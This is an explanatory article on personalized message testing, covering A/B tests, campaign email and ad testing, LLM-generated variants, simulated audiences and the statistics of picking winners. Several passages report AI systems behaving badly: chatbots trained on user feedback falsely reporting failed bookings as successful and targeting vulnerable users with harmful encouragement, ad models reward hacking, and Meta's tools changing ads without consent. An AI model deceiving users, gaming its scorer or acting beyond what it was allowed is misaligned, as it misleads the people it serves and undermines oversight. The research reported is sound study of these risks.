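# Personalized message testing with generative AI as a means of manipulation

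## What personalized message testing is

Personalized message testing means sending different versions of a message to different people, recording how they respond, and using the results to decide what to send next. Shops, charities and political campaigns do it every day, mostly harmlessly, but fraudsters and covert propagandists can use the same method. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made such misuse a greater concern because they can write almost any number of versions at almost no cost.

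### One message through four steps

The process has four steps: writing variants of a message, delivering them, measuring the responses, and selecting among the variants. Variants differ in wording, argument, tone or image.

A hypothetical charity that cleans up rivers has 200,000 email subscribers. Its staff write four variants of an appeal. One opens with a photograph of a dead otter, another with the tonnage of rubbish that last year's gifts removed, a third with a volunteer's letter, and the fourth with a deadline. Software draws 25,000 subscribers at random and splits them into five groups of 5,000. Four groups get one variant each and the fifth gets no email. Over the next two days, 300 people in the otter group click the donation link, and 50 of them give money. In the rubbish group, 200 click and 80 give. In the group without an email, 20 give. The charity sends the rubbish variant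 to the remaining 175,000 subscribers.

This example is an A/B test, an experiment that assigns people at random to different variants and compares their responses. The click-through rate is the share of views that lead to a click. Assuming that everybody opened the email, it was 6 percent for the otter email and 4 percent for the rubbish email. A conversion is the action the sender wants, here a gift. The conversion rate was 1 percent for the otter email and 1.6 percent for the rubbish email, so a charity that chose by clicks would have picked the email less likely to bring in a gift.

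The people who got no email are the control group, and their behavior shows what would have happened without any message. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion or behavior between people who got the message and the control group. For the rubbish variant, it is 1.6 minus 0.4, or 1.2 percentage points. Without a control group, the charity would have attributed all 80 gifts to its email, when about 20 would have come in anyway. Such a test can still rank the variants, but the sender cannot learn from it whether any of them worked.

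### Targeting, tailoring and adaptive selection

People use "personalized" for several activities. Targeting is choosing who receives a message, such as when the charity writes only to people who live near a river. Tailoring is changing the message to fit what the sender knows about the recipient, for instance by naming the river nearest to each subscriber. Microtargeting is sending different messages to narrow groups or individuals based on personal data. Adaptive selection is showing variants, recording responses, and using them to decide what to show next. It requires no personal data. The charity above found a better email knowing only its subscribers' addresses.

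Testing can also produce different kinds of results. The variant about rubbish is a better message for everyone on the list. An email about trout sent to subscribers with fishing licences is matched to a profile. If the charity notices that one subscriber ignores every photograph but opens every email with a number in it, and then sends her numbers, it is choosing messages based on one person's own reactions. Evidence that one of these approaches works is not evidence that the others do, and much of the public argument about the subject doesn't distinguish between them.

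### Testing before generative AI

The idea is at least a century old. *Scientific Advertising* (Hopkins, 1923) described how mail-order advertisers put coded coupons in their ads to trace each reply to its ad. In one example, a man sold a five-dollar article through an ad whose replies cost him 85 cents each. Replies to a second ad, which its writer thought was better, cost $14.20 each. Replies to a third averaged 41 cents each over two years. Hopkins also knew that some ads bring many worthless replies, a problem the river charity avoided, so he judged ads by cost per customer.

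Hopkins compared ads and towns without random assignment, which came late to politics. According to MIT Technology Review, the first randomized controlled trial in modern political science dates from 1998, when Alan Gerber and Don Green of Yale assigned voters in New Haven to receive election reminders through different channels. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) explains how campaigns later built on such experiments. A randomized trial gives the average response to a tactic, analysts look for the kinds of people who responded more than average, and a model then gives every voter in the database a "responsiveness score". Nickerson was director of experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, yet he and Rogers call it difficult to predict who will respond to a particular message.

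That campaign's fundraising emails are the best-documented case of the four steps. The campaign's email director said in *Email Testing* (Sutton, 2013) that about 20 writers produced drafts almost constantly. For each mailing, the team chose four to six drafts, wrote three subject lines for each, and adapted the text to four segments, including lapsed donors and people who had never given. It tested the drafts on a random group from each segment, then tested the winning draft's subject lines, and sent the best combination to everyone else. The Daily Dot reports that the team compared 12 subject lines on June 26, 2012. From small test batches, the team projected that "I will be outspent" would raise $2,540,866 and that the weakest subject line would raise $403,603.

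The sixfold gap is between the best line and the worst, and a competent editor might never have sent the worst one. The email director put the usual gain at 5 to 10 percent, which is still a lot of money for an email that might raise a million dollars. Recipients could see little of this testing. The comparison in ProPublica's *When are 190 emails like six emails* began when a man noticed that he and his wife had received slightly different emails from the same campaign official on the same night. Readers sent in their copies, which came in six versions.

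Donald Trump's 2016 campaign ran 5.9 million versions of its Facebook ads and Hillary Clinton's ran 66,000, according to an internal Facebook paper described in The Star's *Trump’s campaign said it was better at Facebook. Facebook agrees* (2018). Trump's campaign tested versions rapidly to find and spread those that drew the most engagement. The Benton Institute's summary under the same title puts Facebook's revenue from his campaign at $44 million, or roughly seven dollars per version. The campaign ran 175,000 variations on the day of the final debate alone, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Trump campaign’s embrace of Facebook shows company’s growing reach in elections* (2017). People wrote far fewer ads than these figures suggest. Software probably generated the versions by combining a smaller stock of parts. Fifty headlines, fifty pictures and fifty buttons, for example, make 125,000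 combinations.

Facebook's Andrew Bosworth, who had run its mobile ads business, credited Trump's victory to his digital ad campaign. In a leaked memo that Social Media Today quotes, he called it "the single best digital ad campaign I've ever seen from any advertiser". Bosworth knew the campaign's data, but his praise also reflected well on Facebook, where the ads ran. Engagement with ads also does not show that they won votes. Kreiss (2017), in *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion*, considered the evidence for large effects on voters weak and thought such ads were most useful for mobilizing people who already supported the candidate.

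### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known story about personalized persuasion is that of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy in the British SCL group that claimed it could fit political ads to a voter's personality. The story has little to do with testing messages. Some of the firm's data came from a quiz app by the Cambridge academic Aleksandr Kogan. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data on their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people. SCL advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults.

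The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, examined 700 terabytes of material in its investigation of the company. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) confirmed that Kogan's company had passed on data about some 30 million US voters, and that SCL had used it to predict personality and partisanship and to sort people into clusters for advertising. But the ICO thought the 5,000 figure might be an exaggeration. This is supported by its partial list of the company's data sets, where the sets with a count per person add up to about 4,100 data points, and at most 30 million people could have been in all of them. The company used methods from free, widely used software libraries. SCL's own staff had doubts about the predictions, which were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models.

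The ICO found that the company had no involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond early work on membership data from the UK Independence Party. It suspected some use of the data in the 2016 US election but could not establish which data, if any, went into a particular part of a campaign. Other inquiries had less evidence. The US Senate Intelligence Committee never obtained the company's internal communications. The British authorities held them, and the Information Commissioner told UK Parliament that the committee had not asked her office for the evidence. The misuse of data is well established, but nobody has confirmed the persuasive power that the company claimed in its sales pitches.

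### What generative models changed

Every campaign so far paid people to write its messages. Obama's team needed some 20 writers to fill a test with half a dozen drafts. Software could already shuffle headlines and pictures, but writing a new argument, or retelling the same one for a nurse in her fifties, took a person an afternoon. A language model can do either in seconds. Jake Teeny, a marketing scholar who developed a research framework on the subject with Sandra Matz, says in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) that the technology allows an "industrialization of influence", because custom messages that were slow and costly to produce are now cheap. He adds that a fully personalized media feed does not exist yet, and that for now AI helps advertisers more with targeting than with writing for the individual.

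Generative AI has not made the other steps easier in the same way, so human attention has replaced writing as the bottleneck. A model can write thousands of variants, but with groups of 5,000, the river charity can try at most 40 before it runs out of subscribers.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Effectiveness alone does not make personalized message testing manipulative. Rational persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh, while coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative. Manipulation differs from both, but philosophers disagree about what defines it.

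*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Deception is one form of it, because people don't notice that they are being influenced through a false belief. On this view, a targeted ad that shows a doctor's contact details on a health website isn't manipulative. But Susser et al. would condemn the ads if the doctor were a psychiatrist and the ads appeared only to people who seem depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst.

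Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation often happens openly. A father who tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York hides nothing, yet he is manipulating her. If manipulation had to be hidden, it would also stop being manipulation once the victim saw through it, so its existence would depend on the victim rather than the manipulator. Klenk instead looks at how the influencer chose the method. A manipulator wants a certain reaction and does not care whether the method shows the other person any reasons to react that way. Klenk first called this carelessness but now, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, prefers "indifference", because many manipulators work very carefully.

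As a working definition, manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgment, rather than by giving them reasons. This covers most of what both sides worry about.

A charity that tests subject lines usually isn't manipulating anyone. If every line it tries is true and relevant, the winner is the reason that more people cared about. But a line can also win because it slightly disguises a campaign email as a personal one, as "Hey" did for Obama. It was his most successful subject line, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Uglier Campaign Fundraising Emails Make More Money*, and the email director explained that the best lines resembled mail from people one knows.

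A campaign that tells each group something different but true is harder to judge. Suppose it sincerely promises cheaper water to farmers and a rent cap to city tenants, giving each group a reason to support it. Kreiss would call this ordinary politics, in which candidates appeal to groups' interests. It becomes manipulation if the campaign can't keep both promises and relies on neither group seeing the other's message, or if it chooses groups by their fears rather than their interests. A fair check is whether the message would still work on people who had read all the other versions.

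A fraudster who tries five lies by text message and keeps the one that brings in payments is manipulating people on any definition. He follows the same procedure as the charity, which also writes messages, sends them, counts the responses and selects the one that works best. Any difference between the two is in which messages each was willing to test.

### How testing drifts

Good intentions therefore offer less protection than one might expect. The person or program that picks the winning message relies on a table of responses, which doesn't show whether someone gave for a good reason or because of a false belief. Suppose the river charity asks a language model for 1,000 variants, and 20 of them mention a donor, invented by the model, who will double every gift. If the offer raises donations, those 20 will rank near the top, and the charity will send out a false claim that nobody there decided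 to make. This may not count as manipulation under the definition of Susser and colleagues, because the intention is missing. It fits Klenk's definition well, because a sender who selects on responses alone has, by that choice, stopped caring whether the message gives reasons.

There is some experimental evidence for the drift. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write competing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated audience members, played by another model, chose the version they preferred, and the researchers trained each model further on the winners. They did not reward dishonesty, and they instructed the models to stay truthful. But harmful content such as misrepresentation and disinformation became more frequent in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. One pitch for a watch case mentioned a "soft and flexible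 silicone material" that was not in the product description. The absolute changes were mostly small. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in one model's posts, which rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, while disinformation in the other model's posts fell. The gains in appeal carried over to real people, who preferred one trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In booking conversations, it learned to report that failed bookings had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. In therapy-like conversations, the researchers made only 2 percent of the users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those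 users and give them that encouragement, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. This was easier than it would be with real people, because the simulated users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible. Using other language models to screen out problematic conversations before training helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

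## Writing and pre-screening thousands of variants

A sender produces variants by giving a language model a base message and an instruction. The river charity might paste in its appeal about rubbish and ask for 20 versions of up to 60 words. If the instruction also describes the reader, for example as a retired angler who gave last year, the model tailors the text to that person. Software can then load the finished messages straight into a mailing list or an ad account.

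Commercial tools automate most of this. Meta's text generator for Facebook and Instagram ads draws on the advertiser's own text, earlier ads and business page (*Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*), none of which describes the person who will see the ad.

### The cost of 10,000 variants

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. A 60-word variant takes about 80 tokens, so 10,000 variants take about 800,000. Prices vary widely between models. In 2025, Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet models cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, writing the variants costs $12. Repeating a 300-token instruction for every variant adds $9, or 45 cents if the sender asks for 20 variants at a time. Even at ten times these prices, the whole job would cost about $210. Providers also charge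 for any reasoning the model writes before its answer, so a thousand tokens of reasoning per variant would add $150 at the Sonnet prices.

A copywriter who earns $35 an hour and needs ten minutes per variant would take 1,667 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, to write 10,000 variants, at a cost of about $58,000. This estimate is for simple rewording. New arguments would take far longer to write, and no campaign would have ordered 10,000 of them.

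Someone should also read the variants the model writes. At 15 seconds each, this takes 42 hours and costs almost $1,500 at the copywriter's wage, about 70 times the $21 spent on generating them. A sender can therefore now save the most money by skipping this review.

### Fewer ideas than texts

Ten thousand generated texts may contain far fewer distinct ideas. In the sample output that Meta gives developers, the advertiser's text is "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price". The four generated versions add exclamation marks, an emoji and words such as "unbeatable" and "affordable", but all still offer a cheap television. None mentions another reason to buy one, such as watching the World Cup, fitting a small bedroom or replacing a broken set.

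Measurements on other kinds of text suggest that the problem is severe. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model produce 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, about 200 per topic (5 percent) were left. New ideas also became rarer as the list grew. Switching models may not add much variety. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers described time as a river or a weaver.

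The share of duplicates may differ between ads and research ideas, and it depends on how strictly one defines a duplicate. A sender can estimate it by drawing random pairs of variants and checking how often both make the same point. If one pair in 50 does, the collection is about as varied as one with 50 equally common ideas, however many texts it contains. The river charity can test at most 40 variants. If it drew 40 at random from such a collection, it would get about 28 different ideas and use about 12 of its groups to test repeats.

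Rewordings still have some value, since a clear sentence can work better than a clumsy one. But to get new ideas, the sender has to vary the instruction given to the model. Twenty arguments, 25 kinds of reader and 20 tones make 10,000 combinations, much as Trump's campaign combined headlines with pictures. Those combinations still contain only 20 arguments, which someone had to think of or find a way to get from a model.

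### How Meta trained a model on clicks

A sender who has 10,000 variants and room to test 40 needs a way to choose which ones to test. One option is a reward model trained to predict how well a text will score on a chosen measure. Meta built one from its own records and used it to train the language model that writes its ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes the resulting model, AdLlama.

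The data came from advertisers who had written several texts for the same ad. The picture, title and targeting stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute a difference in clicks to the text. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views, and formed about 7 million pairs. In each pair, the text with the higher click-through rate counted as the winner.

These labels are noisy. With a true click-through rate of 3 percent, 2,000 views bring 60 clicks on average, with a standard deviation of about eight. A text with a true rate 10 percent higher than its rival's would still lose about three of ten such comparisons. Facebook's system also did not assign views at random. It was already steering traffic while it collected the data, so some texts may have won because they reached people who click more.

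The reward model gives each text a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a gap of 0.28 gives the higher-scoring text a 57 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded winners as well as possible. The researchers also tried to predict click-through rates directly, but that model ranked similar texts less accurately. On pairs it had not seen, the reward model they used picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even this small advantage can add up over millions of ads.

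The next step was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a score and becomes more likely to write text that scores well. The writer was a version of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, small even when Meta released it in 2023. Meta had already taught it to imitate good ads, some written by a larger model and some by contractors, who followed instructions such as "make actionable", "empathize" and "pose as a question". Training then maximized this quantity:

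score − β × drift − α × length

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the reference model it started from. The constants β and α set the size of the two penalties. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write overly long ads. The drift penalty keeps the model's wording close to normal ad language, because a reward model is reliable only for texts similar to those it was trained on.

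Even with the penalties, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain number of training steps, while their scores kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scorer. Jiang and colleagues dealt with it by stopping at an earlier version of the model, which they chose using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings.

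### The AdLlama trial

Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 US advertisers from February 16 to April 25, 2024. It randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the other 17,632 a model trained only to imitate ads. Advertisers in both groups could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and could run up to five texts per ad. Together they created about 640,000 ad variations.

The click-through rate was 6.7 percent higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), rising from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent, or two more clicks per thousand views. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from just under 1 percent to about 13 percent, so the trial is evidence of an improvement, but the size of that improvement is very uncertain. Simply dividing all clicks by all views gives rates of 3.04 and 3.44 percent, a gain of 13 percent.

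The trial compared two models, so it cannot show how much either improves on human writing. Search ads provide some evidence on that. In *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising*, ads from a specially adapted model, produced with human involvement, outperformed both human ads and those of standard models in two experimental settings. They could also cost more per click, which might offset part of the benefit.

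It is also unclear how much of AdLlama's gain came from better text. Advertisers with access to it created 18.5 percent more variations on average (19.9 instead of 16.8), but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But more variations also give Facebook's delivery system more to choose from, which could raise clicks even if the average text were no better.

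The researchers also didn't measure purchases. They call clicks a proxy for conversions, which were too rare to train on. The river charity's otter email shows how relying on such a proxy can go wrong. All of the researchers were current or former employees of Meta, which sells the ads, but they randomized properly and reported several alternative analyses with similar results.

AdLlama mainly learned what works on average. Its reward model scores a text based on the advertiser's request, without any information about the reader, so a teenager and a pensioner would get the same text. The trial is therefore good evidence that training on past responses can produce a better message for everyone, but it provides no evidence that a model can tailor a message to one person.

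### Meta's tools in 2026

AdLlama wrote only the main text of an ad and learned from one batch of old results. Meta's tools now generate more of the ad and repeatedly use results to produce new versions. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta's marketing chief said in June 2026 that more than 8 million advertisers were using the company's generative tools. That month, Meta announced that its text generator would also write the words inside pictures. It was also testing a tool that shows advertisers which ads perform well and why, uses this to generate new ones, and helps test them. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's promise that the next move will be based on "real performance, not guesswork".

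Pictures and video go through the same process. Meta's software can put a product photo on different backgrounds and deliver the version the audience seems most likely to respond to. Hutchinson's *Meta outlines best practices for AI-generated multimedia ads* (2026) explains that an advertiser can load up to ten images and videos into one ad set and let Meta choose where each appears. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a studio that makes versions of one video by changing its length, sound, captions or ending. Meta also planned to use product data such as price and description to assemble the best-performing ad for each viewer in real time. That would go beyond AdLlama's averages, but it depends on how the platform decides who sees what.

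Some advertisers have found changes to their ads that they never requested. In June the outdoor retailer REI confirmed that Meta had enrolled it in an image tool without its consent. An ad with a distorted bicycle had run on Instagram for about a week, PPC Land reported. Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, relays the bookseller's complaint from Adweek, along with one from the agency Exverus, which reported translated copy and generated images in campaigns where nobody had switched the features on. These reports conflict with the procedure Meta describes to developers for its text generator, in which the advertiser opts in for each ad and an ad created this way normally stays paused until the advertiser has had a chance to preview it.

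In November 2026, the problem extended to prices. Bram Van der Hallen, a marketing adviser, reported that Meta could detect discounts on a shop's website and show them in a copied ad, even if the shop had turned promotions off in the original. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts*, adds that advertisers could prevent this only through a setting in a separate tool, Commerce Manager. Social Media Today had earlier described how Meta's system can show detected offers to the viewers it predicts are more likely to respond. A shop could therefore give discounts to selected customers without having decided to.

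Customers were probably not deceived, because the discounts came from the shops' own websites. A few complaints don't establish how common such changes are among 8 million advertisers, but they show that an advertiser may not know what is in its own ads. Adweek interprets Meta's new terms, in force since October 30, as making advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever the AI creates or changes, even through features that Meta itself turned on. Advertisers would then have to read every variant, which is the expensive part of the process.

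### Testing on simulated people

Meta could train its reward model on billions of ad views. A sender without such records can use an ordinary language model to simulate the audience. The sender writes short descriptions of, say, 100 people, with their age, region, job and politics. The sender then gives the model one description and one variant at a time and has it answer a question as that person would, such as how likely they are to donate. The sender averages the answers for each variant, subtracts the average answer from simulated people who saw no message, and keeps the variants with the largest difference. The sender can use a similar procedure to choose among candidate replies during a conversation.

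Testing 10,000 variants on 100 simulated people takes a million answers. If the model reads 300 tokens and writes five for each answer, this costs about $975 at the prices above. That makes pre-screening much more expensive than writing the variants, though a smaller model or fewer simulated people would reduce the cost. Pre-screening doesn't use up subscribers on tests, and no real person sees the variants that fail.

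The best-known test of such predictions is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), for which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants and 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data, so it is unlikely that GPT-4 was just remembering results.

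But these experiments covered very different subjects, and telling a strong intervention from a useless one is easier than ranking 40 appeals for the same river. Suppose real effects vary across experiments with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 6 points. The correlation between predicted and real effects is then about 0.86. If the real effects of one appeal's variants have a standard deviation of only 1 point and the errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.16. In practice it should be somewhat higher, because variants on one subject share some of the error, and the shared part doesn't affect their ranking. Hewitt and colleagues did find lower accuracy in megastudies, which compare many interventions aimed at the same outcome and are therefore much closer to what a sender of variants needs.

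Simulated people are also too alike. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from a large American election survey in the role of its respondents. The averages came close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little, and the links between people's characteristics and their opinions were often wrong. Small changes in the prompt altered the results, and so did repeating the same prompt three months later. A sender who asks what a nurse in her fifties would think may get a stereotype. This may not matter much for finding a message that works on the whole list, but it matters a great deal for matching messages to profiles, which depends on the differences between people.

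Models simulate people more accurately when they have more information about each person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a model simulate each person from the transcript. The simulations matched participants' answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. In five experiments, the simulated and real effects correlated at 0.98, though a correlation over five points is weak evidence. Few advertisers or fraudsters could interview each of their targets for two hours.

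Even a poor prediction is useful when variants cost almost nothing. If the charity keeps the best-scoring 40 of 10,000 and the scores correlate with real performance at only 0.2, those 40 will be about 0.6 standard deviations better than average. If the true conversion rates of all the variants average 1.6 percent with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the 40 will average about 1.7 percent. The real gain would be smaller because the charity does not have 10,000 truly different variants, as this calculation assumes.

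Choosing the top 40 of 10,000 also selects for the model's mistakes. Some variants score highly because they are good, and others because they appeal to simulated people but not to real ones. The same thing happened with AdLlama, whose scores kept rising while its ads got worse. The predicted results for the chosen variants will therefore be too optimistic, and the charity can only find out which ones work by sending them to real subscribers.

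## Picking the best message for a whole audience

Real responses are better evidence than simulated ones, but chance affects them too. If the river charity sends 5,000 subscribers an email with a true conversion rate of 1.6 percent, it will receive 80 gifts on average, but 70 or 90 would not be unusual. When it tests 40 variants, the one that brings in the most gifts is probably both better and luckier than average. The charity gains less from the test if more of the winner's lead is due to luck.

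### What the winner gains

The calculation needs two quantities. One is t, the standard deviation of the variants' true effects, which describes how much the messages really differ. The other is s, the typical error in measuring one variant. It equals the standard deviation of individual responses divided by the square root of the number of people who see the variant, so halving the error takes four times as many people. If a sender tests k variants and picks the one with the best result, the winner's true effect exceeds the average by about

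m × t² / √(t² + s²)

Here m is the expected maximum of k random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives m as 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 draws, m is about 3.24.

The formula multiplies the winner's average measured lead over the mean by the share of that lead that is real. Measured results vary more than true effects do, because errors add to the real differences. The standard deviation of measured results is √(t² + s²), so the top result is on average m√(t² + s²) above the mean. Only t² / (t² + s²) of the variance is real, and on average the same share of the winner's lead is real. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) derives the case of two variants, where m is 0.56.

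Suppose a campaign measures support for a policy on a 100-point scale. The true effects of its messages have a standard deviation of 1 point, individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the campaign splits 100,000 people equally among the messages.

| Variants | People per variant | Error (s) | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
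| 100 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 1.2 |

Going from 10 variants to 100 raises the true gain from 1.5 to 2.0 points. A language model could write another 900 for a few dollars, but testing all 1,000 would lower the gain to 1.2 points, less than with 10, because only 100 people would see each variant and the ranking would be mostly luck. The best number here is about 70, though any number from 40 to 130 gives at least 1.9 points.

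With an audience of a million people, the campaign's gain would rise only from 2.0 to about 2.7 points, even with the best number of variants, about 450. The gain depends more on how much the variants differ in effect. If the 100 variants are mostly rewordings and their true effects have a standard deviation of half a point instead of 1, the gain drops from 2.0 points to 0.7, because the best variants are closer to the average and the same amount of noise makes them harder to identify.

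All of this assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. If a few variants are far better than the rest, testing many ideas on few people each can be more effective, because an enormous effect will show up even in a small test. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) summarizes theoretical work that recommends this "lean" experimentation when effects are heavy-tailed, and putting everyone into a single test when outliers are rare and people are scarce.

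### How many people a test needs

People who plan A/B tests usually ask how many views it takes to tell two variants apart. If the two click-through rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard answer for each variant is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the test to a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference between two equally good variants. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Telling a rate of 1.0 percent from one of 1.2 percent takes about 43,000 views per variant, and telling 1.0 percent from 1.1 percent takes about 163,000. At 43,000 views per variant, the river charity's whole list would be enough to test only four emails.

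But a sender who just wants the most responses doesn't need this much certainty. Feit and Berman point out that the sender loses nothing by choosing either of two equally good messages. A wrong choice loses many responses only if the messages differ a lot, and then even a small test will usually find the better one. A large test also loses responses, because half the people in it get the worse message.

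Feit and Berman's main example draws on 2,101 earlier website tests, in which the click rate averaged 68 percent and varied by about 3 points between versions. For a site that expects 100,000 visitors, the standard formula requires 18,468 people per version, while the most profitable test uses 2,284. The smaller test picks the worse page 10 percent of the time but produces 476 more clicks overall. For display ads, where purchases are very noisy, the standard formula requires 4.8 million people per group, while the most profitable test uses 11,391.

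People can therefore run useful experiments without meeting the standards for published ones. A fraudster with 20,000 phone numbers could never prove to a journal that one text message works better than another, but he can still make more money by testing messages than by guessing.

The river charity can use the same reasoning to decide how many variants to test. Assume again that the variants' true conversion rates average 1.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the charity tried 40 variants on 5,000 subscribers each, it would probably find one that converts at about 1.9 percent, but it would have nobody left to send it to. With 15 variants and 3,000 subscribers each, it would find a slightly weaker email but could send it to the other 155,000 subscribers. That would bring in about 350 more gifts than the 3,200 it could expect from sending everyone an average email. Its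 original test of four variants would bring in about 270 more.

### The winner's curse

In the example with 1,000 variants, the winner appears to beat the average by 8.7 points, but its true lead is 1.2 points, an overstatement known as the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Valuing Winners* that picking the highest result favors variants whose results are high partly because of noise, so the winner's result overstates how well it will do. Although each measurement is unbiased before anyone looks at the results, choosing the largest one introduces bias.

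Because of the optimizer's curse, a variant can appear to win even when it is no better than the others. If all 1,000 variants were equally good, the top one would still appear to lead by about 8.1 points, which is hard to distinguish from 8.7. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem for business decisions in general. With only three equally good options, the one that looks best seems better than it is by 0.85 times the typical error.

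The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, because their simulation contained a mistake. When the true values are one typical estimation error apart, the best-looking option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.54 times that error, according to their correction (2007), rather than the 0.22 in the original paper. The decision-maker picks the right option 73 percent of the time in that case, so a sender can choose the best message and still expect too much from it.

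Many impressive figures about message testing come from the same data used to pick the winning message. One example is the sixfold gap between the Obama team's best and worst subject lines. Luck probably raised the top figure and lowered the bottom one, so the real gap was probably smaller. Claims from companies that sell testing deserve the same suspicion, unless the companies measured the winner again on new people.

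A second test like this is the most reliable remedy, but it requires more people. Senders with records of earlier tests can instead shrink the result toward the average. They estimate t from the old tests and multiply the winner's measured lead by t² / (t² + s²). In the example, this reduces the lead from 8.7 points to 1.2. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate version for Meta's experiments, which also adjusts the shrinkage for each experiment in case the old tests are a poor guide.

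No correction for the winner's curse works best in every case. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected result did best when treatments differed a lot. When treatments were similar, it was better to pick the winner with one part of the data and measure it with another. Despite the curse, the variant with the best result is still the best choice if all groups are the same size and nothing else is known about the variants.

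### Shifting traffic during the test

An A/B test with fixed groups keeps showing weak variants until the end, even if they are obviously losing. A bandit algorithm shows the better variants to more people while the test is running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines has to decide how long to keep trying new ones before settling on the one that has paid best.

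One popular solution is Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works for outcomes such as click or no click. For every variant, the software counts the views with and without a click. From these counts it calculates a probability distribution over the variant's possible click rates, which narrows as more people see the variant. For each new viewer, it draws one random rate from every distribution, shows the variant with the highest draw, and updates that variant's counts.

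Suppose the first ad has 600 clicks from 1,000 views, the second has 400 from 1,000, and a new third ad has 2 from 5. (Real click rates are much lower, but these numbers are easier to follow.) The draws for the first ad will all be close to 60 percent and those for the second close to 40 percent, while those for the third can be almost anywhere between 10 and 80 percent. The next viewer therefore has an 82 percent chance of seeing the first ad, an 18 percent chance of seeing the third, and almost no chance of seeing the second. If that viewer sees the third ad and clicks, the following viewer's chance of seeing it rises to about 29 percent; if the viewer sees it and doesn't click, that chance falls to about 10 percent.

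The second and third ads have the same click rate so far, but the algorithm has enough data to drop the second and keeps testing the third, which might still turn out to be the best. A simpler rule that always shows the current leader would never test the third ad further. It can even get stuck on the worst ad if that ad happens to get clicks from its first few viewers.

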